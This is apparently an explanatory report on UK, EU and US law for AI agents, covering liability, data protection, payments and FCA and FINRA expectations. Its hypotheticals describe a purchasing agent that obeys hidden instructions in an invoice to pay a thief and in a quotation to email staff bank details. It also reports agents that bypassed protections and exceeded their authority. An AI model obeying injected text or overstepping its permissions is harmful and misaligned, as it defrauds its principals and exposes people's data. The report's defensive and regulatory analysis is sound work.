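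Software contracts also often cap what the supplier must pay. If the cap were one year's fees and the firm paid £50 a month, it could recover at most £600, leaving it £880 short even if it won its case. English law lets courts strike down unreasonable exclusions in standard business terms, but few small firms would go to court over £880. Consumers are better protected, because an unfair term does not bind them and the CMA can act for many of them at once.

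Proving what went wrong is also difficult. The firm knows its own settings, the software company probably holds the record of tool calls, and only the laboratory can examine the model. IMDA's group warned that a model's written explanation of its reasoning may not show how it reached a decision. Running the invoice through the agent again may not show what happened either, because attacks that have worked once often fail the next time. Some of the group's members thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to prove what went wrong inside a model, while others thought courts could handle the question as they do other complicated evidence.

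In this fraud, though, nobody needs to know why the model followed the instructions in the invoice. The record of the tool call would show that the software allowed a payment to an account that was not in the supplier file, and the settings would show who had permitted that. Cases will be much harder when the agent chose badly among several permitted actions. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described liability for harm to consumers as "wide open", and there is little case law on hidden instructions. Many victims will lose too little to justify a test case, and businesses with larger losses have good reasons to settle quietly.

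## Personal data handled by agents

The hidden text in the timber merchant's invoice cost the furniture firm £1,480. Similar text could make an agent send out personal information about the firm's staff or customers, and the firm would have to answer to a data protection regulator. Data protection law applies even if nobody attacks the agent, because an agent that reads business email routinely handles names, phone numbers and bank details.

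The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it are binding and cover personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Most duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data for a controller, on its instructions. The furniture firm chose to have an agent read its purchasing mail, so it is the controller. The software company that runs the agent is normally its processor, and the AI laboratory is normally a further processor under the software company.

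In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) issued *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which explains how the authority interprets the GDPR for organisations that use agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covered similar ground a month earlier in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI. The UK report carries less weight because the ICO describes it in the closing chapter, *Next steps*, as early thinking that readers should not treat as guidance.

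### Reading a mailbox

Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect personal data for a specific purpose and not to reuse it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose. To pay an invoice, the purchasing agent needs the supplier's name, the bank details and the order. It doesn't need another email in the same mailbox, in which a delivery driver explains that he missed a delivery because of chemotherapy.

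A firm could define the purpose of an agent's data processing as "running the office", which would make almost any email relevant. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) identifies overly broad purposes as a risk of agents. It also tells organisations not to give an agent information just because the information might be useful later.

The driver's email raises a further problem because health data is special category data, which the law protects more strictly. The firm needs an additional legal ground to use it, and the ICO warns that an agent may use or infer such data while pursuing a goal unrelated to health.

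A firm can often limit the personal data an agent accesses by narrowing the agent's request. In an example from the AEPD, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, which exposes everyone on it, or ask the organiser about that one employee. The purchasing agent could likewise search for messages from known suppliers and leave the rest unopened.

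### Keeping a memory

An agent's long-term memory can hold rules for doing a task, past cases and facts about people. The furniture firm's refund agent might store the fact that a customer returned a bench because arthritis made it hard to use. That may help the customer on the next call, but it also leaves the firm with a health record that nobody decided to create.

Purpose limitation and minimisation also apply to an agent's memory, and the firm must delete data it no longer needs. The firm remains the controller even if the memory is stored on the software company's servers. If a person asks, the firm must be able to find, correct and erase the data the agent has stored about them. The ICO says that one false entry in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions.

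The AEPD recommends dividing an agent's memory by purpose, and where necessary by case and by user, so that, for example, a refund agent's notes do not reach an agent that screens job applicants. It also suggests expiry dates and an option to switch memory off. Telling an agent to ignore stored data does not remove that data from its memory.

Activity logs also retain personal data, and firms easily overlook them. If a firm uses one model for purchasing, refunds and recruitment, the model operator's logs may combine prompts from all three. The AEPD advises firms to have the operator keep almost none of this content and to store a separate log for each purpose under the controller's rules. The firm still needs enough records to investigate an attack.

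### Passing data to an outside tool

When an agent calls another company's service, the AEPD would treat that company as having the same role it would have if an employee had done the job by hand. The AEPD's main cases, applied to the furniture firm, are as follows.

| Tool call | Role of the outside company |
|---|---|
| Look up timber prices, without identifying anyone | None under data protection law |
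| Send a customer's complaint to a translation service | Processor for the furniture firm |
| Fetch an employee's bill from a car hire company | Separate controller of its own records |

A processor needs a contract that limits what it does with the data, and if it is abroad, the transfer may need extra safeguards. If the translation service also uses complaints to train its own model, it is pursuing its own purpose and generally becomes a controller for that use. The furniture firm then needs a legal basis for handing over the data. It also has to tell customers who receives it.

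Agents make personal data harder to control because they may choose a service during the task and can accept terms. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that gives consent on a user's behalf in exchange for access to a news site, which creates a relationship with a data controller the user has never heard of. An approved list of services largely prevents this if someone has read each service's terms and checks them again when they change.

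### Deciding about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job applicant normally counts as such a decision, but paying a packaging company does not. The controller may make these decisions only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If a company's Dublin branch uses an AI agent for recruitment, the branch is the controller.

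Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to recruitment agents, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties. In September 2026 the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, sent a warning to a company considering an AI tool for screening CVs, as it announced in *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026).

Having a recruiter approve whatever the agent ranks highest does not avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and an agent's ranking of job applicants looks very similar.

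The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some restrictions on automated decisions, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*, a law firm's commentary. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the new provisions were in force by February. A British firm can therefore let an agent make more decisions alone, but it must tell people about significant ones, let them contest the result and provide a human who can intervene.

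Data minimisation also matters when agents search the web. Suppose the furniture firm's purchasing agent has to check whether a new upholsterer is insured. If it searches freely, it might also collect details of the upholsterer's divorce, old addresses and political posts, which the firm doesn't need. The AEPD warns that research agents can compile exhaustive reports on individuals without any legal basis.

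### When an injected email leaks staff bank details

Suppose the purchasing agent also repays employees' expenses, so the firm has given it a spreadsheet with the names and bank details of its 14 employees. An attacker emails the agent a quotation for varnish, with hidden instructions to send the spreadsheet to an outside address. The agent, which still has its original permission to write to anyone, sends it at 6 p.m. on Friday.

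When a firm's agent sends personal data to a thief, that is a personal data breach under the GDPR. The definition covers a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure, whether accidental or unlawful. It applies even if nobody broke into the firm's systems and the agent used valid credentials. Regulators already treat an employee's email to the wrong address as a breach, and the case is stronger when the recipient is a thief.

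A controller must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Account numbers combined with names and an employer make fraud and convincing scam calls easier, even though the numbers alone don't let a thief empty an account, so the firm should notify the ICO. If the risk to the employees is high, the firm must also tell them without undue delay. It would be wise to tell them anyway so that they can warn their banks. If ordinary code had blocked the outgoing email, there would probably have been no breach to report.

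The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, takes this to mean reasonable certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. On Monday the events might run as follows:

1. At nine, the software company's monitoring flags an unusual attachment.
2. At eleven, the software company tells the furniture firm that its agent may have sent a file to an unknown address.
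3. At two, the office manager opens the log and finds the staff spreadsheet.

The deadline would then be two o'clock on Thursday. If the message at eleven had already identified the spreadsheet and the recipient, the firm would have until eleven that day. The software company's discovery at nine does not start the controller's 72 hours, but a processor must report a breach to the controller without undue delay.

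The agent's log contained the evidence from Friday evening onward. A log entry that nobody has read is unlikely to make the firm "aware", though this could be less clear if another agent reads the logs and raises an alert that no person opens. A firm gains little by leaving logs unread, because its security duty includes being able to detect a breach promptly. It can also send the ICO an incomplete report on time and add details later.

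#### What the firm must show about its security

The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. In a 2023 ruling on the hacking of the Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's highest court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. British courts may consider the ruling but are not bound by it.

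Even though prompt injection has no cure, the firm would still have to explain why its purchasing agent could email a staff file to a stranger. To defend itself, it would need its risk assessment, permission settings, results of tests with hostile emails, and contract with the software company. It would also have to explain why it gave the agent all 14 employees' bank details when a payment tool could have looked up one account at a time.

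The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, sets a minimum standard called the "Rule of 2". An agent may do at most two of the following without human supervision: process input that could be hostile, access sensitive information, and act automatically. It comes from a 2021 rule for browser software that Meta and others have adapted for agents. The purchasing agent fails the standard because it reads strangers' mail, holds bank details and sends email by itself. The AEPD's rule does not bind a British firm, but the firm could have applied this simple test before the breach.

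The AEPD wants an agent that takes automatic actions on untrusted input to have no access to "sensitive information or personal data". Applied literally, this rule would require a person to approve a great many actions, because even an invoice from a self-employed upholsterer contains personal data. A more practical rule would cover only data that could cause real harm if it leaked.

The firm also cannot simply blame the office manager for missing the email. According to the AEPD, human supervision does not replace the controller's duty to take care in choosing and designing the system. Employees can claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, including for distress, and the controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. Employees are therefore in an easier position than a supplier who has to prove negligence.

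Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has received its first notification of a personal data breach caused by an attacker using an AI agent. The AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes how the agent searched for weaknesses and then logged in. Vázquez Paredes (2026), in *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque*, adds the authority's assessment that AI makes known techniques faster and more adaptable but does not create new threats. The purchasing agent's leak is different because the firm's own software discloses the data.

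Firms may hesitate to report such an embarrassing incident. The AEPD, which received more than 2,700 notifications in 2025, notes in its *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (2026) that notifying does not necessarily lead to proceedings.

### The ICO's enquiries and its plans for a code

In its January report, the ICO held organisations responsible for their agents, as other regulators do, and listed several new risks, including unclear controller and processor roles along the supply chain, more automated decisions, and personal assistants that concentrate information about their users. It also found that design choices, such as which databases an agent can access, affect how the law applies. In May the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agentic AI as part of its work for 2026/27.

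On 8 October the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the regulator was reacting to cases in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The enquiries are not findings that anyone broke the law.

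The same announcement covered the models that agents run on. Ten developers had changed, or committed to change, how they handle personal data: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO is monitoring whether they deliver. Stan explains that xAI was the eleventh company in the programme, until the ICO paused that work to formally investigate xAI's chatbot, Grok.

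The regulator also acknowledged that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and it is raising this with the government. Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that removing a person's details from a model that has already learned from them is an unsolved problem. The furniture firm can delete a customer from its refund agent's memory but not from the laboratory's model. Training data can also include passwords and API keys, and Poireault reports that the ICO is concerned attackers could extract them and use them to enter other systems.

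The ICO says an agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance, yet it accepts that the underlying models were built in ways that are hard to reconcile with the same law. The ICO's decision to seek commitments first is defensible, because taking every major model off the market would be drastic, but commitments are harder to enforce than orders.

The ICO's six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents closed on 20 November. The responses will inform its guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Breaching a statutory code is not in itself unlawful, but courts and the regulator must take the code into account where it is relevant. Until the code is in place, British firms have only the general law and a January report, which its publisher says they should not rely on.

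### Spain's advice to people who use agents

A consumer who has an agent sort family photos or book a holiday is usually outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal and household activity. The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the agent, which is a controller whenever it uses the data for its own purposes. The four UK regulators' joint statement on personal agents also focuses on suppliers.

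The AEPD's February guidance did not cover household use. On 27 October the authority published *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, ten points of advice for users that create no duties. It suggests five questions to ask before handing over a task: what the agent can see, what it can remember, what it can do in the user's name, where it sends the data, and whether it affects anyone else.

The AEPD tells users to grant "accesses, not blank cheques". For example, an agent might be allowed to read one folder but have to ask before changing or deleting anything. Users should type passwords and card numbers into a secure form, not the conversation, and remove unneeded names from documents before sharing them. According to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026), the authority also advises against permanent authorisations and recommends reviewing the agent's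 memory and history.

Much of this depends on what the supplier offers. Where a service offers only all-or-nothing access, the AEPD can only suggest that users consider whether the task justifies full access. It also notes that users who accept every permission out of tiredness are not exercising control, but users who are careful about permissions will see more requests.

### Can a useful agent see less?

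Companies that contributed to the ICO's January report disagreed about data minimisation. Many wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may access for each purpose, perhaps granting more access once it has proved reliable. Others wanted agents to have broad access from the start, because context helps them learn and personalise their work. Some warned that restricting data and tools would significantly limit what agents can do.

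The ICO supported existing law, under which an agent may use only the personal information its purpose requires. But it admitted it was unclear which technical measures could let an agent both get good results and handle data properly.

Purpose-by-purpose access creates more work and more interruptions. If the furniture firm uses agents for three purposes and has six data stores, someone has to make 18 access decisions, which might take an afternoon. A company with 200 purposes and 500 databases has to make 100,000. Most will be easy refusals, but the firm first has to know what each database contains, and emails and meeting notes are hard to catalogue. The agents will also stop more often to ask for data they turn out to need, which adds to the approval fatigue described earlier.

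Separated agents may also miss connections. One agent that handled both refunds and purchasing might notice that every bench that split came from the same batch of timber. But it could find this from order and batch numbers alone, without customers' names. Minimisation restricts personal data, so a firm can keep much of the benefit of combining records by sharing other data freely between agents.

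Agents can even reduce the exposure of personal data. The AEPD points out that an agent can process sensitive records without showing them to staff, or hide details that might bias the person making the final decision. Both advantages depend on the system being designed to provide them.

The conflict is hardest to resolve for personal assistants. An agent that reads all of a user's messages might learn that her mother is ill and suggest moving a work trip before she asks. To do this, it has to read health information that seemed irrelevant to managing a calendar, and the mother never agreed to let it. Asking one narrow question at a time would miss the illness, because nobody would have known to ask about the mother.

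In July the UK Government published *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), which asked for evidence on whether minimisation, purpose limitation and the division between controllers and processors remain suitable as AI, including agents, develops. The call for evidence closed on 9 September and could lead to more guidance, targeted changes to the law or fundamental reform.

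There is a good case for clearer rules on who is the controller when several companies run an agent. The case for relaxing data minimisation is weaker while prompt injection remains unsolved, because an attacker who misleads an agent can steal any data the agent can read. The varnish quotation could expose 14 employees' bank details only because the firm had given the purchasing agent access to them.

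## Agents that make payments and financial decisions

The purchasing agent reads bank details to pay people, so it falls under payment law as well as data protection law. In the UK, the main rules are the Payment Services Regulations 2017. HM Treasury acknowledges in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) that these regulations predate the development of AI and may not fully accommodate agents. Agents already make payments on a large scale elsewhere. The Chinese payment service Alipay handled 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week in February 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review that the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned from one of its executive directors.

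### Where a payment needs a person

A £640 bank transfer for packaging goes through five steps:

1. **Consent.** The furniture firm and its bank agree how the firm will approve payments. A payment is authorised only if the firm consents to it in that way. The firm can consent to a whole series of payments at once, but a person has to do so.
2. **Authentication.** The bank checks that the instruction comes from its customer. For most online payments it must ask for two of three things: something the customer knows, has or is, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. This assumes that a person is present.
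3. **Instruction.** The customer supplies the amount and the account details. The bank usually compares the payee's name with the name on the account and warns the customer if they differ. It expects a person to read the warning.
4. **Settlement.** The banks move the money, often within seconds. Nobody has to be present, and the transfer is hard to reverse.
5. **Dispute.** If something goes wrong, the customer complains, and the bank asks who approved the payment and how careful they were. Both questions assume that a person made the decision.

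Authentication is the biggest difficulty for agents that make payments. For an online payment, the bank has to tie its authentication check to a specific amount and payee, so an office manager might get a request on their phone to approve £1,480 to an unfamiliar account. If the firm gives the agent everything needed to pass the check, the agent can pay without this approval, but the office manager loses a last chance to stop a theft.

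A better option is a list of trusted recipients that the customer has confirmed, because the rules let a bank skip the check for payees on it. If the furniture firm had put its suppliers on such a list and not given the agent access to the phone, the agent could have paid the packaging company on its own, but a payment to the thief's account would have needed the office manager's approval.

The government has committed to removing the detailed authentication rules from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. Agents would work better with fewer interruptions, but the check on new payees is worth keeping because it works even when the model has been misled.

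Open banking, which lets outside companies start payments from a customer's bank account, has a similar problem. Mills points out that its consent model requires a person to click "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that works for days or weeks. HM Treasury is considering a new right that could help by requiring banks to let an authorised company set up a mandate for a series of payments whose amounts and dates can vary.

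### Signed mandates

Without waiting for new laws, payment networks and AI companies have proposed digital records that show a merchant or bank what a user allowed an agent to do. These records work much like the delegation credentials covered earlier, but contain details of a purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses three signed records. Suppose a customer asks her AI agent to buy a garden bench for under £300 within a week. She signs an intent mandate, which contains the request, price limit and deadline. When the agent finds a bench, a cart mandate records the exact item, price and merchant. She signs this too if she is present; otherwise, the intent mandate lets the agent complete the purchase within her conditions. The card network and the bank then receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

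Other schemes record less or serve a different purpose.

| Scheme | What it records |
|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | The merchant, maximum amount, currency and expiry time for a single payment |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | A signature that identifies the agent to the merchant and shows whether it is browsing or paying |
| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | A card token tied to a registered agent and to the permission the customer gave it |

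A signed mandate makes some disputes much easier to settle. If the agent buys a £450 bench, the customer can show that she set a limit of £300. But if a web page with hidden instructions steers the agent to a fake shop that charges £280, the purchase meets every condition she signed. A list of acceptable merchants would reduce this risk, but it would stop the agent from finding a good bench at a shop she had never heard of.

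The schemes are private arrangements, so they cannot change what a bank owes its customer by law. Mills also warns that the standards do not work together. A customer may have to cancel an agent's authority separately on each platform, and each scheme's rules may decide who pays for a mistake.

### The FCA's expectations

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a web page for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It explains how existing law applies to agentic AI, and it creates no new duties. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes the page in detail.

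The FCA's main concern is agents that do more than give information, such as those that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A company that offers such an agent has to work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation (permission to operate). Some products will need it at launch, and others may need it later as they gain new functions.

Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the regulatory line at the point where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. That is a useful rule of thumb, but an agent can cross the line before any money moves. Explaining what an index fund is counts as information, but telling a user to put her £5,000 into a particular fund because of her age and income may be regulated financial advice, even if she places the order herself. The FCA accepts that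 the distinction is harder to draw when a language model uses personal context, as most personal agents will.

#### Why the label does not matter

The FCA tells companies that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation. Parliament sets the boundary of regulation according to what a business does. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, certain information services, credit broking and financial advice.

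The Payment Services Regulations exempt companies that provide only technical support for payments and never hold the money. But the exemption does not cover payment initiation, which means starting a payment at the customer's request from an account the customer holds with another provider, such as a bank. Similarly, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that a system that only passes card details to a merchant may need no authorisation, while one that can start payments or hold funds in its own wallet may be providing a regulated service.

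The company that sells the purchasing agent may well be providing a payment initiation service, however it describes the product, if the agent runs on the company's servers and sends orders to the furniture firm's bank. It probably isn't if the agent only prepares a list of payments that the office manager releases through the bank's own software. Providing regulated services without authorisation is a criminal offence, and the FCA says it will use its powers to intervene if necessary.

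#### What regulated firms and their managers answer for

A bank remains responsible for complying with the rules even if it buys its AI from another company. Senior managers answer for the models used in their areas. They should be able to show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. The FCA can take action against a senior manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

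Mills found that no firm wanted to change this regime. Mills expects the regime to work well while people make the decisions and AI assists them, but expects more strain when AI prepares actions for a person to approve or acts alone within agreed limits. In those cases, a manager may not be able to tell how the system reached a result. Firms therefore want guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for agents.

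The senior managers regime does not cover specialist payment companies and electronic money issuers, which are likely to handle many agent payments. HM Treasury has asked whether managers at these companies should have more responsibility.

Firms also have to prepare for customers who act through agents. A bank should know how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

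The law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether a bank can refuse all payments made by AI agents. The FCA's Consumer Duty, a set of binding rules that requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, might oblige banks to accommodate customers who want autonomous payments. The same duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, so a bank could use it to justify a refusal. Asking customers to confirm payments to new recipients looks easier to defend than refusing or allowing all autonomous payments.

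AI providers should give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information, and back them with operational safeguards. Companies must also consider how well their own platforms and those of their commercial partners would withstand disruption.

The FCA offers help with testing through its AI Lab and plans an Agentic Policy Sprint for firms, policymakers and technology providers. It has not set a date, but those interested can register. It will update its web page regularly and keep assessing agents as they change. By the end of November, it had outlined good and poor practice. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

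### What the Mills Review proposes

Sheldon Mills delivered the review in July 2026. Its recommendations to the FCA have no legal force. One is that the FCA should lead work on a trusted framework for agents, with minimum conditions for any agent that acts for a consumer.

The framework would link a digital identity, which establishes who the human is, to a separate agent ID, which establishes which agent is acting. The UK has no register of companies that operate agents, so when an agent asks a bank to make a payment or release data, the bank may be unable to tell it from an impostor. Mills recognises the value of near-universal digital identity, which Estonia and India already have, but does not propose a particular system for the UK.

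The consumer's authority would have to be bounded, revocable and verifiable. For example, a customer might let an agent move up to £200 a month between her current account and two named savings accounts. She could withdraw that permission at any time, and both banks could check it immediately without asking her to log in again. The bank would have to establish that a transfer falls within a mandate that is still in force, rather than rely on her having once clicked "agree".

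Mills prefers to develop these standards as part of Open Finance, the FCA's programme to let consumers share data from savings, pensions, insurance and other products. The standards would then apply widely, but the review acknowledges that agents may spread before Open Finance is ready. A separate agent protocol could come sooner, and the two approaches can be combined. Companies are launching personal agents quickly, so starting with a narrow protocol for payments seems wiser than waiting for Open Finance.

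#### How many consumers would let AI decide

Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK bank account holders for the review in April 2026. It found that 36% would use AI that assists them with their finances, 30% would use AI that acts with their permission, and 20% would use AI that acts autonomously within goals they had set. Among people who already use AI, 28% would use the autonomous kind. Of all those surveyed, 24% said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

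The respondents were reacting to descriptions of future products. They also belonged to an online panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than the general public. The decline from 36% to 20% is more informative than either figure alone, because the same people were less willing to use AI the less control they would have over it.

When Yonder asked respondents what would make them more willing, the most common answer, given by 32%, was clear protection if something went wrong. Yet only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to compensation after taking financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. The rest believed they had protection or did not know. Disclaimers of the kind the FCA wants could correct this misunderstanding if people read them.

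### Agents at American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises brokerage firms in the US. Its rules bind its members, but its annual oversight report only explains what it has observed and how existing rules apply. The 2026 report's chapter *GenAI* covered AI agents for the first time.

According to the chapter, agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or disclose sensitive data. Their reasoning may be hard to trace, and a general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge for specialised work. A badly designed reward, the score a model is trained to maximise, could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors. Agents also share the common faults of generative AI, such as invented facts and bias.

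FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human review, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. These suggestions create no new duties, but Rule 3110 already requires each broker to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. A broker that let an agent trade without any such controls would struggle to show that its system met this requirement.

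*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's follow-up post in January, lists the kinds of agents that brokers were beginning to explore, including agents that monitor trading for manipulation and agents that devise strategies and execute trades. For trading, US law already goes further than FINRA's suggestions. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers with direct market access to use automatic controls that block orders above preset limits. These limits apply regardless of how an agent arrived at its order.

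FINRA writes about agents that brokers use, while the FCA also addresses technology companies and customers who bring their own agents. FINRA has since published its 2027 report. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI.

### Was the diverted payment authorised?

In the timber merchant fraud, the purchasing agent paid £1,480 to a thief. Under the UK regulations, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the firm authorised the payment, it can get its money back only under separate fraud rules or through a claim against somebody else.

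The firm could argue that nobody had consented to this payment, because it had allowed the agent to pay suppliers, not thieves. The regulations partly support this argument, because a record that somebody used the right credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised a payment. The bank would answer that the firm had agreed to a procedure, given the agent everything it needed to follow it, and never told the bank about any limits.

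The firm would usually be bound if the office manager had made the payment, but the law of agency is hard to apply to software. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that there is no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. A court might treat the agent as the firm's tool, which would favour the bank.

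Even if a court found the payment unauthorised, the firm could still struggle to recover the money. A customer bears the whole loss if it was caused by their gross negligence in protecting log-ins, and the bank would argue that giving log-ins to an agent that reads strangers' mail was grossly negligent. The bank's terms may also give the firm less protection than a consumer, because banks can exclude several statutory protections for businesses with ten or more staff, and the furniture firm has 14.

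The firm is also too large for the UK's reimbursement scheme for people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, which covers only consumers, small charities and the same very small businesses. The bank did not make an error by paying the account number it received, although it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. The firm will therefore probably lose the £1,480 unless it can recover something from the software company.

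An American firm would probably also lose, but for a different reason. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted as law, governs most business bank transfers. If the bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The court therefore does not first have to decide whether the agent exceeded its authority.

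An exception applies if the customer proves that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who had gained access to its payment systems. The American firm could argue that the thief only wrote an invoice and never had such access. The bank would reply that controlling the agent amounts to having access. Article 4A's drafters were not thinking of prompt injection, and either argument could succeed.

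### When a consumer's personal agent pays

Consumers have stronger rights than businesses, but the rules protect them in different ways. Suppose a personal agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and sends £280 from its user's bank account to a thief.

| Place | The consumer's protection | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Refund of unauthorised payments, less up to £35, and reimbursement of up to £85,000 for people tricked into paying, usually less up to £100 | The thief tricked the agent, not the consumer |
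| US | Loss on unauthorised transfers limited to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or log-in within two business days | The consumer gave the agent access |
| EU | Refund of unauthorised payments, less up to €50, but no general right to reimbursement for people tricked into paying | The payment may count as authorised |
| Singapore | Under official guidelines, banks and then telecoms companies bear losses from certain phishing scams if they failed in their own duties | The guidelines cover people who enter their details on fake websites |

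In the UK the consumer could be left without either kind of protection. Her bank might refuse to refund the payment as unauthorised, arguing that she authorised it when she set up the agent. It might also argue that the reimbursement scheme doesn't apply because nobody deceived her. It would make little sense for her to lose both protections because the thief deceived her software. The FCA could remove the doubt by stating that deceiving a consumer's agent counts as deceiving the consumer.

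American consumers are in a weaker position. Under official commentary on the federal rules for electronic transfers, a consumer who gives a relative or colleague her card to use is liable if that person spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting the transfers. A bank would apply the same reasoning to an agent. The consumer could reply that the commentary refers to a "person" and that software isn't a person, but the company that runs the agent is. A credit card would protect her better because US law caps her liability for unauthorised use at $50. She would still have to show that the agent lacked authority.

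EU and UK laws on unauthorised payments have the same origin, so they differ mainly in how they treat people who are tricked into paying. EU legislators have provisionally agreed new payment rules that would require refunds when a thief impersonates the consumer's bank, but not when the consumer pays a fake shop. The AI Act does not say when an agent has authority to pay, although Mills says the EU is addressing agent authorisation through the Act and the new payment rules. The Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so from December 2027 its strictest duties will apply to an agent that decides who gets a loan, but not to one that only makes payments.

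#### Mistakes within a budget

A consumer can also lose money without any fraud. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. She has not approved any individual purchase, so it is unclear which purchases are unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators might divide authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within specified limits.

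This would settle some cases. If the agent made four payments of £30 in a month, the fourth would exceed the budget, and the bank could refund it if the bank was able to check the limit. If the agent spent £90 on three useless subscriptions, it would stay within the budget, and the user would have to rely on her right to cancel or a claim against the agent's developer. No UK payment rule makes a developer pay for a poor choice that its agent was allowed to make.

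Merchants worry about the opposite case, in which they did nothing wrong. Suppose an agent orders a £2,000 sofa, the shop delivers what the agent ordered, and the customer tells her card company that she never wanted it. If the card company reverses the payment, the shop may lose the money and have to collect a used sofa. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* examines who merchants think should be liable in a £2,000 dispute and calls the question unresolved. It reports that merchants are willing to accept agents but are "waiting to be told what to move towards".

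HM Treasury has consulted on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). The FCA is due to review which activities need authorisation within three to six months of July, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Neither the consultation nor the review would settle who pays for the sofa unless the new rules also cover mistakes that involve no fraud and no breach of the agent's limits.

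## Records, incident reports and investigations

When a customer disputes a £2,000 sofa order placed by her agent, the shop and the card company need to know what she told the agent and what it did next. An insurer looking into the timber merchant fraud would have similar questions. Much of this evidence will exist only if someone decided beforehand to keep it.

### What an investigator needs

To reconstruct one action by an agent, an investigator needs six records, linked by a timestamp and a common reference number. For the fraudulent payment, these records would be:

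| Record | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The firm's standing instructions, the day's task and the version of the model |
| Text read | The text extracted from the invoice, including the words nobody could see on screen |
| Tool call | The exact request to pay £1,480, with the account number |
| Permission used | The log-in or token, its limits and who granted it |
| Approval | None, because the payment was under £2,000 |
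| Result | The bank's confirmation and the ledger entry |

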